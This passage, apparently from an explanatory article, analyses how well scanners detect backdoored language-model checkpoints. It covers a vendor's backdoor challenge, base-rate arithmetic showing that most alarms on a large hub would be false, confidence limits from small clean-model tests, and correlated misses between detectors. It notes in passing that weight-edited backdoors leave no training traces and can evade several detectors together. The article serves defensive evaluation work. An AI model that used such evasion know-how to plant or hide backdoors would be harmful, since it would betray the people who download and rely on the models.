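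Vulcora said that every published scanner it could run on these models had missed the backdoor, and that a couple had ranked a clean model as more suspicious. After the reveal, it announced that the backdoored model had been the least suspicious of the seven. Vulcora built the models, chose which scanners to run, and has its own detection product, Protora, so it benefits if other scanners look weak. The hash fixed the answer in advance but doesn't show whether Vulcora ran the scanners properly. A reader replying to ArianVR in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* asked for each scanner's scores on all seven models, which would let others check the claim.

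The rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. With the teaching model excluded, a scanner that ranked the models at random would put at least one of the five clean decoys above the backdoored model five times in six. With all seven models included, it would rank the backdoored model last one time in seven. Testing only one backdoored model also can't give a useful estimate of a scanner's detection rate, since even a scanner that catches nine backdoors in ten could miss that one.

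However, Vulcora offers a plausible explanation for the misses, which is that scanners look for statistical traces of learning and its backdoor has none. That fits the difference between backdoors a model learns from poisoned data and those an attacker builds directly into the weights. Vulcora also admits that it can't recover such a trigger itself.

### One altered model in a thousand

Suppose a public hub has 100,000 checkpoints and attackers have altered 100 of them. The Microsoft Research detector for edited neurons caught 91.4 per cent of altered checkpoints in its tests and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones. If it kept those rates on the hub, the results would be:

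| | Altered checkpoints | Clean checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 9,690 |
| Passed | 9 | 90,210 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The share of flagged checkpoints that are really altered is

$$
\frac{100 \times 0.914}{100 \times 0.914 + 99{,}900 \times 0.097} \approx 0.9\%
$$

or about one in 107. In a test with equal numbers of altered and clean models, about 90 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector is no worse on the hub, but there are 999 clean checkpoints for every altered one, so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. At an hour per flagged checkpoint, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to investigate them all.

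A lower false positive rate helps, but most alarms would still be false. At HTell's published rates, a scan of the same hub would catch 99 of the 100 altered checkpoints and wrongly flag about 2,100 others. Only about 4.5 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The true share of altered models on public hubs could also be much lower than the one in a thousand assumed here. If attackers had altered only ten of the 100,000 checkpoints, about one in 1,000 of the Microsoft Research detector's alarms would be correct.

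Passing the scan lowers the chance that a checkpoint has been altered from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, since only nine of the roughly 90,200 checkpoints that pass would be altered. A company choosing between several similar models can therefore sensibly avoid any that the detector flags. The operator of the hub can't remove every flagged model without wrongly removing thousands. The benefit to the company depends on the 91.4 per cent detection rate, which could be much lower if the attacker had planted the backdoor in some other way.

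### What a clean record on 13 models shows

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models they tried. If the models are independent, the calculation used earlier for test prompts also gives the highest false positive rate $f$ that is compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$
(1-f)^{13} = 0.05
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%
$$

On the imaginary hub, a rate of 21 per cent would mean about 21,000 false alarms. The scanner may well be far better than that, but a test on 13 models is too small to show it. To show at the same level of confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms on the hub, as many as there are altered checkpoints.

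The calculation also assumes that the tested models are a fair sample of the models on the hub. People upload models they have trained on narrow subjects, merged with other models, compressed, or altered to stop refusing requests. A detector that raised no false alarms on ordinary models might flag any of these.

### Adding a second check

A second detector can reduce the number of false alarms. If it examines only the checkpoints that the first one flagged, the odds after both checks are

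$$
\frac{P(\text{altered})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{d_1}{f_1} \times \frac{d_2}{f_2}
$$

Here $d_1$ and $f_1$ are the first detector's detection and false positive rates, and $d_2$ and $f_2$ are the second detector's rates among checkpoints the first has flagged. If the detectors are independent, $d_2$ and $f_2$ equal the second detector's rates across all checkpoints.

Suppose the second detector also catches 91.4 per cent of altered checkpoints and wrongly flags 9.7 per cent of clean ones. If the two detectors are independent, both will flag about 84 altered checkpoints and 940 clean ones. About 8 per cent of the checkpoints flagged by both are then altered, nearly nine times the share after one check, but the second check misses about eight altered checkpoints that the first caught.

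The improvement is much smaller if the same clean models tend to set off both detectors. The table assumes that the second detector still catches 91.4 per cent of the altered checkpoints it examines.

| Clean checkpoints flagged again by the second detector | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% (independent) | 940 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 4,845 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,690 | 0.9% |

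Different detectors are likely to share some false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) investigates natural backdoors, weaknesses that resemble planted ones in models nobody has tampered with. The researchers used detectors based on known attacks to search for them in 40 image models and 14 language models from the internet. If a clean model has a natural shortcut to one answer, two detectors that search for such shortcuts in different ways may both find it. Fine-tuning on a very narrow task could also affect both a check on the weights and a check on the outputs, even though these might seem more independent.

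Different detectors can also miss the same backdoors. In the Electra-Base models, gentle training lowered the detection rates of all three detectors that Yan and colleagues tried, although two search for triggers and the third examines only the weights. An attacker who hides a backdoor from one detector may therefore hide it from another without trying.

Measuring how often two detectors wrongly flag the same models takes many clean models, because only those flagged by the first detector are informative. HTell wrongly flagged about 15 of its roughly 700 clean models. If a second detector cleared all 15, its false positive rate among models that HTell wrongly flags could still be as high as 18 per cent. Researchers can train more clean models themselves, as Hughes and colleagues did for *ToxScreen*, but these would be less varied than the models on a public hub, which researchers can't be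 sure are clean.
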